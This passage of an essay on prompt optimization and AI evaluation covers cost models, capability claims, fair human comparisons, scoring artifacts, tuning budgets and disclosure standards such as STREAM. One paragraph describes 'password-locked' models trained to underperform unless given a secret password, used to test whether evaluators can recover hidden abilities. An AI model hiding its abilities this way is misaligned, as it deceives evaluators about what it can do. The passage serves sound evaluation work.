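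Testing the combination you will deploy matters for compliance as well as accuracy. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) checked four models against rules for how banks should treat customers. Of the four, qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant when a second step reviewed its answers (93.6%) and the least compliant when it had to search for the policy (82.1%). The intervals for neighbouring models overlap, so the exact ranks are uncertain, but the model's drop was statistically significant. A buyer who expects to change models often can also look for a harness that suits most of them, which *When Agents Fail* (2026) supports when the model isn't fixed in advance.

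For the last step, the yearly cost of an option is roughly:

cost = *N* × (*c* + (1 − *s*) × *L*) + (1 + *u*) × *T*

Here *N* is the number of queries a year, *c* the price of one query, *s* the held-out accuracy and *L* the cost of a wrong answer. *T* is the cost of one round of tuning, including labels and staff time, and *u* is the number of times a year the buyer has to retune. An option that uses the plain prompt has no tuning cost, so the last term is zero.

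Suppose a wrong answer costs 50 cents, a round of tuning costs $3,000, and the buyer expects to retune twice a year. Model X is cheap and improves a lot with tuning. Model Y gives better answers before tuning but costs more per query.

| Option | Accuracy | Price per query | Cost of 100,000 queries | Cost of 1,000,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, plain prompt | 80% | 0.5¢ | $10,500 | $105,000 |
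| X, tuned | 86% | 1.0¢ | $17,000 | $89,000 |
| Y, plain prompt | 84% | 2.0¢ | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Y, tuned | 85% | 2.2¢ | $18,700 | $106,000 |

Tuned X has the highest accuracy, but it's the cheapest option only above 450,000 queries a year. Below that, the buyer should choose Y with its plain prompt. The choice also depends on a two-point difference in accuracy between tuned X and plain Y. If their results differ on 15% of 500 held-out tasks, that difference has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the buyer should repeat the calculation with differences of zero and four points. SIREN's verdicts are about whether tuning beats the plain prompt, which is only one part of this decision.

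The search for a better prompt is often the smallest expense. Aali and colleagues' most expensive optimization run cost under $10. But MIPROv2's prompts added an average of 1,816 tokens to every query, compared with 164 for the template that asked for reasoning. At Astra's list price of $10 per million input tokens, the longer prompts would add about $18,000 per million queries and the shorter ones about $1,600. Discounts for repeated text can cut these added costs by up to 90%. Since both kinds of prompt were almost equally accurate in that study, most buyers would do better with the shorter one.

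A model's price can matter just as much. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 70% on Cursor's test at $8.23 per task, while Claude Fable 5 scored 70.5% at $17.32. Choosing Fable 5 would mean paying about $9 more per task for half a point of accuracy, which is rarely worthwhile.

Retuning is the hardest cost for buyers to predict, because it depends on when the vendor changes the model. A tuned prompt may not help the changed model. In the chess study, Lesort and colleagues tried Flash Lite's best prompt on seven other models, and it lowered the scores of five. After an update, the buyer should run the plain and tuned prompts again on the kept tasks. This costs little, and the buyer needs to pay for a new search only if the tuned prompt no longer scores higher than the plain one. If model X needed retuning five times a year instead of twice, tuning it would pay off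 only above 900,000 queries.

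## Supporting a scientific claim about a model or a method

A buyer only needs to know which option works best on their own tasks, but researchers usually want to make more general claims, such as that a model can do arithmetic or that one optimizer is better than another. Four kinds of claim are common, and supporting each one requires measuring a different quantity.

| Claim | Quantity it needs | Common mistake |
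|---|---|---|
| The model can do X | A lower limit on best-case performance | The prompt does part of X |
| The model cannot do X | An upper limit on best-case performance | The search for prompts was too weak |
| The model does X reliably | Performance over the prompts it will actually receive, with repeated runs | Testing one good prompt |
| Method P beats method Q | Tune-then-deploy performance of both, at stated budgets | Tuning Q less than P |

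An optimized prompt is most useful for supporting a claim that a model can do a task, because one prompt with a high held-out score is enough. It is much less useful for supporting a claim that a model can't do the task, since a failed search may have missed a better prompt.

The third claim needs the most runs. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability on each question by the model's probability of answering correctly. Above one threshold, the model solves the question reliably, and below a second, tiny threshold, a right answer is practically impossible. Many questions fall between the two, and a test that counts the best of many attempts will count some of them as solved. To show with 95% confidence that a model gets a question right at least 90% of the time, a researcher needs 29 right answers in a row, since 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047. If each run uses a different prompt, drawn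 at random from those that users write, the 29 successes also account for differences in wording.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish a system's competence, which is what it knows, from its performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction for language. For example, someone who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

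*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes how psychologists use the distinction between performance and competence to compare minds. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When researchers show them objects that float without support, they stare for longer, as if surprised. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never its grammar.

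Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines need the same care, and draws three rules from experiments on image recognition:

1. Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a picture can fool a vision system while people notice nothing. When researchers made the system look through a model of the human retina, the changes needed to fool it also fooled people who saw the picture briefly.
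2. Give people the machine's limits. Some systems label a pattern of noise "crossword puzzle", which looks absurd until one learns that they must choose from a fixed list. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict.
3. Fit the task to each side. People recognize an object from a small patch of a picture until the patch shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Machines' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, but it collapsed in the same way on patches chosen for machines.

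The third rule supports giving each model its own prompt. It also suggests how to argue that a system cannot do something. Firestone's example is a study in which nine image-recognition networks judged whether two shapes were the same, and all nine performed at or near chance. The networks could tell whether two shapes touched, so the pictures weren't the obstacle, and people chose between the same two answers. Ruling out other explanations for the failure one by one is more convincing than a long search that found nothing, though the result still applies only to that type of network.

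Single failures are especially weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a model may fail an item because the wording is ambiguous or the scoring program can't read the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar case from tests of whether models can follow another person's false belief. A base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, may be unable to reply in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong one.

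However, a page of optimized instructions may well teach a model how to do the task, whereas watching an object float doesn't teach a baby that objects fall.

### What a model would do if it tried

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) offers a definition that makes the distinction testable. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it tried. An output counts as an attempt at X if aiming at X explains the output better than anything else does, so the definition doesn't assume that models have intentions.

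Their behavioral test for an attempt is that the output should change when the question changes and stay the same when only the wording changes. A model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" should give a different answer when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question asks for "the sum of" the two numbers. If the prompt also says "Whatever I ask, output 57", the model answers the original question correctly but would also answer 57 to the new one, so its correct answer is no evidence that it can add.

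The full procedure is:

1. Write many questions that call for X.
2. Run them under several sets of conditions, such as different prompts.
3. Discard outputs that don't count as attempts.
4. Conclude that the model can do X if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the outputs that remain.

This is close to best-case performance, because one good set of conditions is enough. Harding and Sharadin therefore want each model in a comparison to have its own best prompt, and they criticize HELM for using the same prompts for all models.

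The third step can make a model look better than it is. A model that is bad at addition may answer 56 to one wording of a question and 58 to another. The test would discard both answers as non-attempts, although they are the failures the researcher needs to count. Right answers are probably more stable than wrong ones, so the filter will tend to remove more wrong ones. Harding and Sharadin present the test as only one possible version and warn against drawing conclusions about a model that "tries" on a narrow range of questions. Reporting accuracy with and without the discarded outputs would show how much the filter affects the score.

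They treat the prompt as part of the conditions, but suggest that complex software around a model, such as a chain of several model calls, effectively creates a new model. On this view, a high pipeline score is evidence of what the pipeline can do. To claim the same ability for the model inside it, a researcher should test that model with a single call.

### Whether the prompt reveals an ability or supplies it

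Harding and Sharadin use their test to exclude "gerrymandered" prompts, such as one that contains the answer for the model to repeat. A prompt that explains the solution method is harder to classify. The model's answers will change with the question but not with its wording, so they count as genuine attempts, but the test can't show whether the model could have applied the method without the explanation.

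Telling the model which format to use, or that it may reason before answering, clearly reveals an ability the model already has, because it adds no information about the task itself. Notes with the answers to particular items clearly supply the ability. Worked examples and advice can do either. Harding and Sharadin think examples help partly by showing the model which task to attempt, while a request for step-by-step reasoning raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. But an example can also demonstrate a technique the model has never used.

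Three tests help to separate these cases.

The simplest test is to remove the worked examples from the optimized prompt and run the rest. If the score hardly changes, the examples weren't responsible for the gain. A large fall is ambiguous, because the examples may have taught the task or just shown the format. The researcher can then substitute examples with the same format from an unrelated task. If these restore most of the lost score, the original examples mainly taught the format.

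Another test changes surface details of the task, such as names, numbers and file paths, while keeping the reasoning the same. Harding and Sharadin describe how McCoy and colleagues did this with BERT, an early language model that scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from shortcuts, such as answering yes when the sentences shared enough words, and its accuracy fell on new examples where those shortcuts gave the wrong answer. An optimizer can write similar shortcuts into a prompt, and a held-out set from the same benchmark won't expose them, because they work there too.

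The third test is to remove every sentence in the prompt that explains how to solve the task. Researchers can also ask the model, without the optimized prompt, how it would solve such a task. If it describes the same method, the prompt probably elicited a method it had already learned. If it can't, the prompt may have supplied the method.

Here is how the results might look for an invented model and task:

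| Prompt and items | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Default prompt | 30% |
| Optimized prompt | 60% |
| Optimized prompt without worked examples | 56% |
| Optimized prompt without the solution method | 37% |
| Optimized prompt, items with changed names and numbers | 58% |

The gain survives the change of surface, so the model isn't relying on details of the items. But it loses 23 of the 30 points when the solution method is gone. "The model can solve these problems when told how" is a fair conclusion. "The model can work out how to solve these problems" isn't. (The losses needn't add up to 30, because an example may illustrate the same method that the instructions explain.)

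Dumitrescu and colleagues' HotpotQA results fit the same pattern. GPT-4.1 Mini could follow the search instructions that GPT-5 wrote, but it didn't come up with them when shown only its overall score. It might have done so with more feedback, since GEPA's results suggest that feedback on individual failures matters a lot.

Whether an ability came from the model or from the prompt matters when a researcher wants to explain the model's behavior or predict its performance on tasks for which nobody has written detailed advice. It doesn't matter for some other claims, such as those about how much a model could help an attacker, because an attacker who copies the prompt gets the same help either way.

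### Comparing models with people

Human participants in an experiment usually get instructions and often practice questions, so a model that receives only the question is at a disadvantage. Lampinen, whom Harding and Sharadin cite on fair comparisons, examined this problem using sentences that have clauses inside other clauses, such as "the keys that the man by the doors is holding are old". An earlier comparison had given guidance on the task to people but not to models, and concluded that people did better. That conclusion no longer held when Lampinen gave the models similar guidance.

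The guidance may have taught the models the task, but it may also have taught the participants. Comparing models with people requires only that both get similar help.

A fair comparison of models with people also requires judging their mistakes by the same standard. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses a bias that the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", which is judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. A researcher who expects near-perfect grammar from a model, but excuses people's errors as lapses of attention, will find a difference even if both make the same number of mistakes.

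Microsoft's study of medical diagnosis has the opposite imbalance, because the system had more help than the physicians. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the study in October, when it also appeared in *Science*. The system, MAI-DxO, worked through 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It was right 83% of the time, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. General physicians were right 22% of the time without reference material and 36% with textbooks and web search. On cases from American emergency admissions, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

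*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the experiment. Each case began with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or AI system could then ask questions and order tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answered each request, revealing only what the request covered. If a test was missing from the published case, the model invented a plausible result, so that the lack of a result wouldn't reveal that the test was irrelevant. Another model graded the final diagnosis.

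Both sides therefore received the same information about the patient, but they worked differently. MAI-DxO makes one language model act as a panel with five roles: ranking the likely diseases, picking tests, arguing against the leading theory, watching the cost and checking for errors. The physicians, who had a median of 12 years' experience, had no such panel.

The earlier version tested whether the panel explains the machine's lead by giving models only a short prompt on how to ask questions and order tests.

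| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, short prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, set for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With the short prompt, OpenAI's o3 was already far ahead of the physicians. In the cheaper setting, the pipeline added only 1.3 points but cut the cost by about 70%. The pipeline therefore can't explain most of o3's lead, although it raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies.

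The 79.9% and 85.5% figures probably include cases that were available during development. Nori and colleagues held out the 56 most recent cases, but neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 56, while 243 and 260 out of all 304 cases match them. Tuning to the other 248 cases may have helped the pipeline a little, but it couldn't account for a lead of 60 points.

The automated marking is also an unlikely explanation. The marker was o3, which might mark answers in its own style too generously. But Nori and colleagues had physicians grade 56 diagnoses from MAI-DxO and 56 from people, and the physicians disagreed with o3's marks on only five of the 112. In four of those five, they thought the marking was too strict.

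The choice of physicians is a bigger limitation. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) rightly restricts the comparison to generalists. 박 reports that hospitals would normally give such cases to specialists or a team. Access to references alone raised the generalists' accuracy by 14 points, so colleagues with the right expertise might raise it much further.

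The study is good evidence that MAI-DxO diagnoses these written cases more accurately than a generalist working alone. It doesn't show that the system is better than a hospital, or that physicians who failed a case lacked the knowledge to solve it. Microsoft has started a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should provide more direct evidence about medical practice.

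### When rigid scoring makes prompts look important

Some of the differences in scores between prompts may come from how researchers score the answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that scoring programs often mark a correct answer wrong because it has an unexpected form, and that a new prompt changes the form of an answer more than its substance.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the original prompts into 12 templates, which differed in wording, the labels of the answer options and the way they asked for a response. They then compared conventional scoring with scoring by a language model that judged whether each response meant the same as the correct answer.

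On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's small Gemma-2 model ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under conventional scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point when the judge scored the answers.

The ranking of models also became more stable. The table gives the average correlation between the rankings from two templates for the same four open models. A value of 1 means the order never changes.

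| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.96 whether a program or a judge scored the answers. The program could recognize when two differently written expressions were equal. A carefully written program can therefore work as well as a judge.

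This is strong evidence that some reported sensitivity to prompts is spurious, but it doesn't show that scoring alone caused the difference. On the three benchmarks in the table, the conventional method compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the answer options, while the judge scored a response that the model had to write. On GPQA, the judge was instructed to ignore any explanation. If the models explained their answers as they went, some of the added stability may have come from reasoning, as it seems to have for Qwen3 4B in Aali and colleagues' experiment.

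Averages can also be stable when results on single questions differ. For each benchmark, human annotators marked one model's responses to 50 questions. All 12 templates led to the same verdict on 73% of the questions, but on only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, so the choice of template could decide whether the answer was right on almost half of the GPQA Diamond questions.

The study tested only paraphrased templates, although its title refers to prompt sensitivity in general. None of the templates added worked examples, advice or a solution method, so the results are little evidence about the gains that optimizers get from such additions. They are still a good reason to score both the default and optimized prompts with a tolerant method as well as the benchmark's own. If the gain disappears under the tolerant method, the optimized prompt mostly helped the model satisfy the benchmark's scoring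 program. A developer may want exactly that when other software has to read the answers, but it isn't evidence of a new ability.

### Comparing methods with equal tuning

A claim that method P beats method Q can be wrong even if every score is accurate, because researchers usually know their own method best and tune it most. They run the baseline with its default settings or try only a few quick variations.

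Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work* (usually cited as Dodge et al.), studied this problem in the training of language models, where researchers try many settings and keep the one with the best validation score. They proposed reporting the expected best score as a function of the number of trials, *n*:

E(*n*) = Σ *v* × [Pr(*V* ≤ *v*)ⁿ − Pr(*V* < *v*)ⁿ]

Here *V* is the validation score from one trial with random settings, the sum runs over the possible scores *v*, and the bracketed term is the probability that the best score is exactly *v*. The formula is the same as the one for a user's expected best of *k* tries, with trials in place of prompts. A researcher who has already run a random search can estimate both probabilities from its scores, without further training.

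Suppose method P has five equally likely settings, which score 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70, and method Q has five that score 63, 64, 65, 66 and 67. If the scores contain no sampling error, the expected best scores are:

| Trials | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 65.0 |
| 2 | 64.0 | 65.8 |
| 4 | 67.2 | 66.4 |
| 10 | 69.4 | 66.9 |

Q is the better choice for someone who can run only two trials, and P is better for someone who can run four. If Q's inventors give it ten trials and give the baseline P only two, they can expect to report a lead of 2.9 points for Q, although Q would score 2.5 points less than P if both had ten. Unequal tuning can even produce a gap between two runs of the same method, since P scores 9.4 points more with ten trials than with one.

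Card and colleagues found real cases of this. On a test that sorts film reviews into five grades of sentiment, logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had a higher expected score than a neural network when each had fewer than ten trials, but a lower one when they had more. In another experiment, which compared three ways of representing words, the simplest was best for time budgets under two hours, an intermediate one was best between about six hours and a day, and the one needing the most computation was best with ten days.

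Card and colleagues also reexamined a published comparison in which a model called DGEM beat three others on SciTail, a set of science questions about whether one sentence follows from another. They estimated that a random search would need about 20 trials to match DGEM's published score and two to match that of the simplest baseline. With a large tuning budget, all four models improved substantially on their published scores, and which model scored best depended on the budget. The original paper didn't report how the models were tuned, so these estimates may not match the number of trials actually run.

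Giving both methods the same number of trials makes a comparison fairer but doesn't guarantee that it's fair, even if every trial uses the same amount of compute. One method may have more settings to search, and years of experience may already have narrowed the sensible range for a popular method. A comparison with unequal tuning budgets can still be informative if the method with the smaller budget wins, since tuning it more wouldn't be expected to reverse the result. If the method with the larger budget wins, either the method or the extra tuning could be the reason.

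Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, prove that the estimator is biased and tends to give values that are too low. For example, if a search of five trials scored 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70, its best score is 70, but the formula with *n* = 5 gives 67.9. The formula assumes that the five scores are drawn with replacement, so some sets of draws miss the 70. Tang and colleagues derive an unbiased alternative. Averaging the best score over every possible group of *n* different trials also avoids the bias.

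A more basic problem for prompt optimizers is that the formula assumes independent trials. GEPA writes each candidate in response to earlier ones, so shuffling its candidates as if they came from a random search would give a meaningless curve. Instead, the researcher has to repeat the whole search to estimate each method's tune-then-deploy performance. A few repeats at one realistic budget are more informative than a single search at a very large budget.

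Nobody has tuned the default prompt, so it is a poor baseline for a claim that a new optimizer is better than existing ones. A stronger baseline uses the same budget for a simple method, such as random search over instructions and worked examples. It should also include a plain request for step-by-step reasoning, which produced nearly all of the gain in Aali and colleagues' study. If an optimizer beats the default prompt by six points but does no better than this baseline, the six-point gain shows only that the default prompt was bad.

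## Reporting a score and checking a published one

People who publish an optimized score know how many prompts they rejected and which items they used to choose the best one. Readers need the same information to tell what the score estimates, and it usually fits on one page.

### A reporting form

The last column shows the form filled in for models A and B from the earlier example, with 95% intervals. We assume that an evaluator tested all five prompts on 1,000 held-out questions and that the scores happened to match the true accuracies.

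| Field | What to write | Models A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The decision or claim the score is for | Depends on the report (see the next table) |
| Quantity | Best-case, typical, motivated-user or tune-then-deploy performance, or a difference between prompts | Depends on the report |
| Allowed prompts and tools | What the search could change, with the model version, output limit and other settings | Five prompts that users wrote, one model call, no tools, at most 2,000 tokens per answer |
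| Search budget | Candidates, scored runs and money, including abandoned attempts | 5 candidates and 2,000 runs per model |
| Choice of winner | Who or what chose it, and on which items | A program took the top scorer on 400 development items, which was prompt 5 for both models |
| Default score | The default prompt's held-out score, with an interval | Prompt 1: A 50% ± 3.1, B 66% ± 2.9 |
| Winner's score | The same for the winning prompt, on the same items | Prompt 5: A 78% ± 2.6, B 70% ± 2.8 |
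| Spread | The range over prompts and, if known, the average weighted by use | A 50–78%, average 56.7%; B 66–70%, average 66.7% |
| Running cost | The price per query with each prompt | 0.4¢ with prompt 1, 1.2¢ with prompt 5 |
| Prompt text | The full text, or the reason for withholding it | Depends on the report |

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) sets useful minimums for how specific each entry should be. A benchmark's name must include its version, a description of how the model sampled its answers must include the number of attempts per task, and a cost must be given in tokens, money or time.

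The search budget is the hardest field to fill in afterwards, because people forget the prompts they gave up on. *MERCI Cards* (2026) proposes writing a short record for every configuration a team runs, whether or not the team releases it. The results from discarded prompts are also worth saving because the bootstrap test for lucky winners requires them. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) recommends keeping the full text of every answer too, so that others can re-score the answers with a different program.

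### Three headlines from the same data

Suppose three people use these results. The first must decide whether either model exceeds a risk threshold of 75%, the second is buying a model for staff who write their own prompts, and the third studies how prompts affect models.

| Field | Risk finding | Purchase recommendation | Scientific claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could an attacker with a good prompt get more than 75% from either model? | Which model would give our staff more right answers? | Does changing the prompt affect A more than B? |
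| Quantity | Best-case performance | Typical performance | Change in accuracy between two named prompts |
| Result | A's one-sided 95% lower limit is 75.8%; B scored 70% | A 56.7%, B 66.7% | A gains 28 points, B gains 4 |
| Prompt text | Withheld from the public and shared with a government institute | Available to staff | Published in full |

The other fields stay the same. The headlines would be:

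- Risk finding: "Model A exceeds the 75% threshold with a prompt that some users already write. Model B scored 70%, but we tried only five prompts and can't rule out that a better one would take it over."
- Purchase recommendation: "Choose model B if staff will write their own prompts. They would get about 67% of answers right with it, compared with 57% with model A."
- Scientific claim: "Replacing prompt 1 with prompt 5 raised accuracy on this task by 28 points for model A and 4 points for model B."

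"Model A beats model B, 78% to 70%" would also be accurate, but only a company that planned to give everyone prompt 5 should act on it. The scientific headline leaves out the claim that A has more ability than B, because nobody has tested whether prompt 5 reveals an ability the model already has or supplies that ability.

Since one set of scores supports all these headlines, an evaluator could look at the results and then pick the question with the most flattering answer. Writing down the question and the deciding criterion beforehand prevents this. Marchenko and Somov did so for the follow-up studies in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*. Of their 18 predictions, five held, nine failed and four held in part. They counted one prediction as a failure even though recalculating its threshold after seeing the data would have made it a success.

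### Signs that a best-case score stands in for a typical one

Phrases such as "up to", "best of five" or "at maximum effort" are signs that a published score measures best-case performance. Other signs are a prompt or harness that customers won't receive, and a single score reported without its spread or running cost.

The reader should ask for the average single-attempt score of the setup they would use, and for results with several ordinary prompts. The checklist that authors complete for conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics covers part of this. According to *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026), one item requires authors to specify whether a result is a single run, a mean or a maximum.

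It also helps to ask which users the test represents. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's department for innovation and industry (ISED), recommends stating whether an evaluation concerns typical, power or malicious users.

### Signs that a failed search stands in for inability

A common warning sign in a published paper is a title about what "AI" can't do when the methods section names only one model and one prompt. *Frontier Lag* estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in its sample of evaluation papers drew conclusions about AI as a category. Among full-text articles on models that can reason before answering, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on. Readers of the other articles can't tell whether a model that failed a task had reasoning turned on.

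Low scores on easy tasks, refusals counted as wrong answers and a missing search budget are further signs. The reader should ask for:

- the techniques that the evaluators tried, including those that didn't help;
- held-out scores at several search budgets;
- transcripts of failures, with a cause for each (METR's guidelines have evaluators describe the cause of failure for every test run that fell short of the best score);
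- a test of the search itself on a model that is known to have the ability.

For the last of these, METR suggests testing the evaluators' methods on a "password-locked" model, which developers train to perform badly unless the prompt contains a secret password. If the methods can't recover an ability the evaluators know is there, their failure to find one in another model is weak evidence that it is absent. Recovering the hidden ability would be only moderately reassuring, since an ability that training has hidden may be easier to recover than one that needs a clever tool.

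Without such evidence, the claim should shrink to what the evaluators observed, for example "none of the 40 prompts we tried scored above 41%".

### Signs that the winner's score comes from the data that chose it

When a prompt is chosen and scored on the same items, the report usually mentions only one set of items or gives a "validation score" as the final result. A gain of a few points on a few dozen items should also raise suspicion, especially if the report doesn't say how many prompts were tried.

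*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) optimized prompts for models that check AI-written clinical notes. The selected prompts improved scores by five to seven points on the 20 consultations used to accept or reject prompts, but the gains disappeared on 47 held-out consultations. Before the researchers discovered this, one search had already produced its prompt as a finished file. That prompt raised false alarms 21.9% of the time on new data.

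They then adopted two rules that a reader can ask about. They measured the default prompt on the held-out set before starting the search, so they needed that set only once more, to test the winner. They also issued a new prompt only if it beat the default on the held-out set. Under the second rule, they withheld a prompt that had gained 5.2 points on the acceptance set, where it won eight comparisons and lost three. Two equally good prompts would produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time.

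So the reader should ask how many candidate prompts there were, which items were used to choose the winner, and how both prompts scored on items not used in that choice. If the evaluators have no such items left, they could at least use their saved item-by-item results for a repeated-split estimate or a bootstrap test.

### STREAM and what developers disclose

Several groups have tried to make disclosure routine. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard for describing chemical and biological benchmark tests in model reports, the documents developers publish with new models. The standard has 28 criteria, and a report can satisfy each one fully, partially or not at all.

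Three criteria concern elicitation. The report should identify the model version tested and explain how it differs from the released one. It should state which safeguards were active and whether the testers tried to get around them. It should list the elicitation methods, including prompts, sampling, tools and scaffolding. To earn full credit on the third, the report must describe in detail how the testers designed the prompts, with examples if possible, and give the limits on time or tokens and settings such as temperature.

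STREAM requires a suitable summary of the results, usually the mean or maximum, with a measure of uncertainty. Full credit also requires a reason for choosing that summary and the number of runs. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean to show typical behavior and the maximum to show the most worrying output. In their invented example, the mean is 47.3% and the best run scores 68.8%, so a reader who saw only one would badly misjudge the other.

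STREAM is weaker on selection. None of the criteria explicitly requires the number of prompts tried or a separation between the items that chose the prompt and those that produced the score. The standard's own sample text for elicitation describes generating five answers to each question and keeping the highest-scoring one, which overstates what someone who can't recognize the best answer would get. The sample text also describes developing the prompts on a subset of the test's items, without saying whether those items counted toward the final score. A developer could therefore satisfy STREAM and still report an inflated number. (STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so this doesn't contradict its aims.)

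Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. At least one report partially satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria they summarized. No report even partially satisfied the other seven, including those on elicitation methods and on evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion. The best-documented test at least partially met 11 of 20 applicable criteria in the o3 report, 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and five of 19 in the Gemini report.

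In OpenAI's report, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that required picking one right answer. When the test's makers later used a harder version that required finding every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had hidden o3's improvement over o1. OpenAI disclosed which version it used, but not how that choice might affect the scores. The test's makers published their recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out.

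The comparison's three authors also helped write STREAM. The reports predate STREAM, so the results show a baseline more than compliance with it. Reporting may have improved since.

Broader audits from 2026 suggest that most published scores come with far less information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results from 30 organizations. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and the output limit was missing for 95.6%. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

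Much of this collection comes from leaderboards and automatic converters, so a setting may count as missing even if a developer reported it in an appendix. Readers of the leaderboard still don't see that setting, however. When several organizations reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences will be sampling error, which the threshold doesn't account for.

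Governments are also writing guidance. NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments until March 2026 on a draft that includes a stage on analysis and reporting (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document that covers elicitation experiments. Both documents concern automated tests, where a program or model grades the answers.

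### Objections to full disclosure

The first worry is that developers may train later models on published test content, which would ruin the test. ISED therefore recommends keeping a large part of a test set private. This is a good reason to withhold the held-out items but a weak reason to withhold the prompt, because its worked examples can reveal only development items if the development and held-out sets don't overlap. The evaluator can also replace those examples with descriptions, though others then couldn't repeat the test exactly.

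Misuse is a stronger objection to publishing the prompt. A prompt that gets a model to carry out a cyberattack is useful to an attacker, so a risk report shouldn't print it. STREAM allows developers to omit sensitive details without losing credit if they share them with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides a statement for the report. Readers then have to trust an organization whose work they can't check, so the report should disclose how independent it is and how much time it had.

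Very little of the form is sensitive, however. Knowing the number of candidates, how the data were split and the intervals would hardly help an attacker. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may also withhold elicitation details because the details are commercially valuable. A company may reasonably protect a prompt it sells, but its report should then give commercial value as the reason, not safety.

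Whether reporting costs too much depends on the field. Most entries are already in the evaluator's logs, and McCaslin and colleagues found that many of STREAM's criteria need only a few sentences. Measuring the spread over prompts requires extra runs, but these can be cheap. All the model queries for Marchenko and Somov's study of three benchmarks, including the searches, cost $89.82. Tests of agents can cost much more, and a single run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $19,000. An evaluator who can't afford to repeat such a run should write "not measured" in the spread field.

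Staff time may be a bigger obstacle than computing. Reuel and colleagues note that forms evaluators must fill in by hand duplicate work and have not been widely adopted, and they propose collecting the fields automatically from existing records. That would work well for settings and scores but less well for how the winning prompt was chosen, because evaluation software doesn't record the prompts someone tried by hand before starting the official search.

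An evaluator with time to fill in only part of the form should start with the search budget and how the winning prompt was chosen. If the prompt is public, someone else can later measure its spread, cost and accuracy on new items, but only the evaluator knows how many other prompts were tried and rejected.
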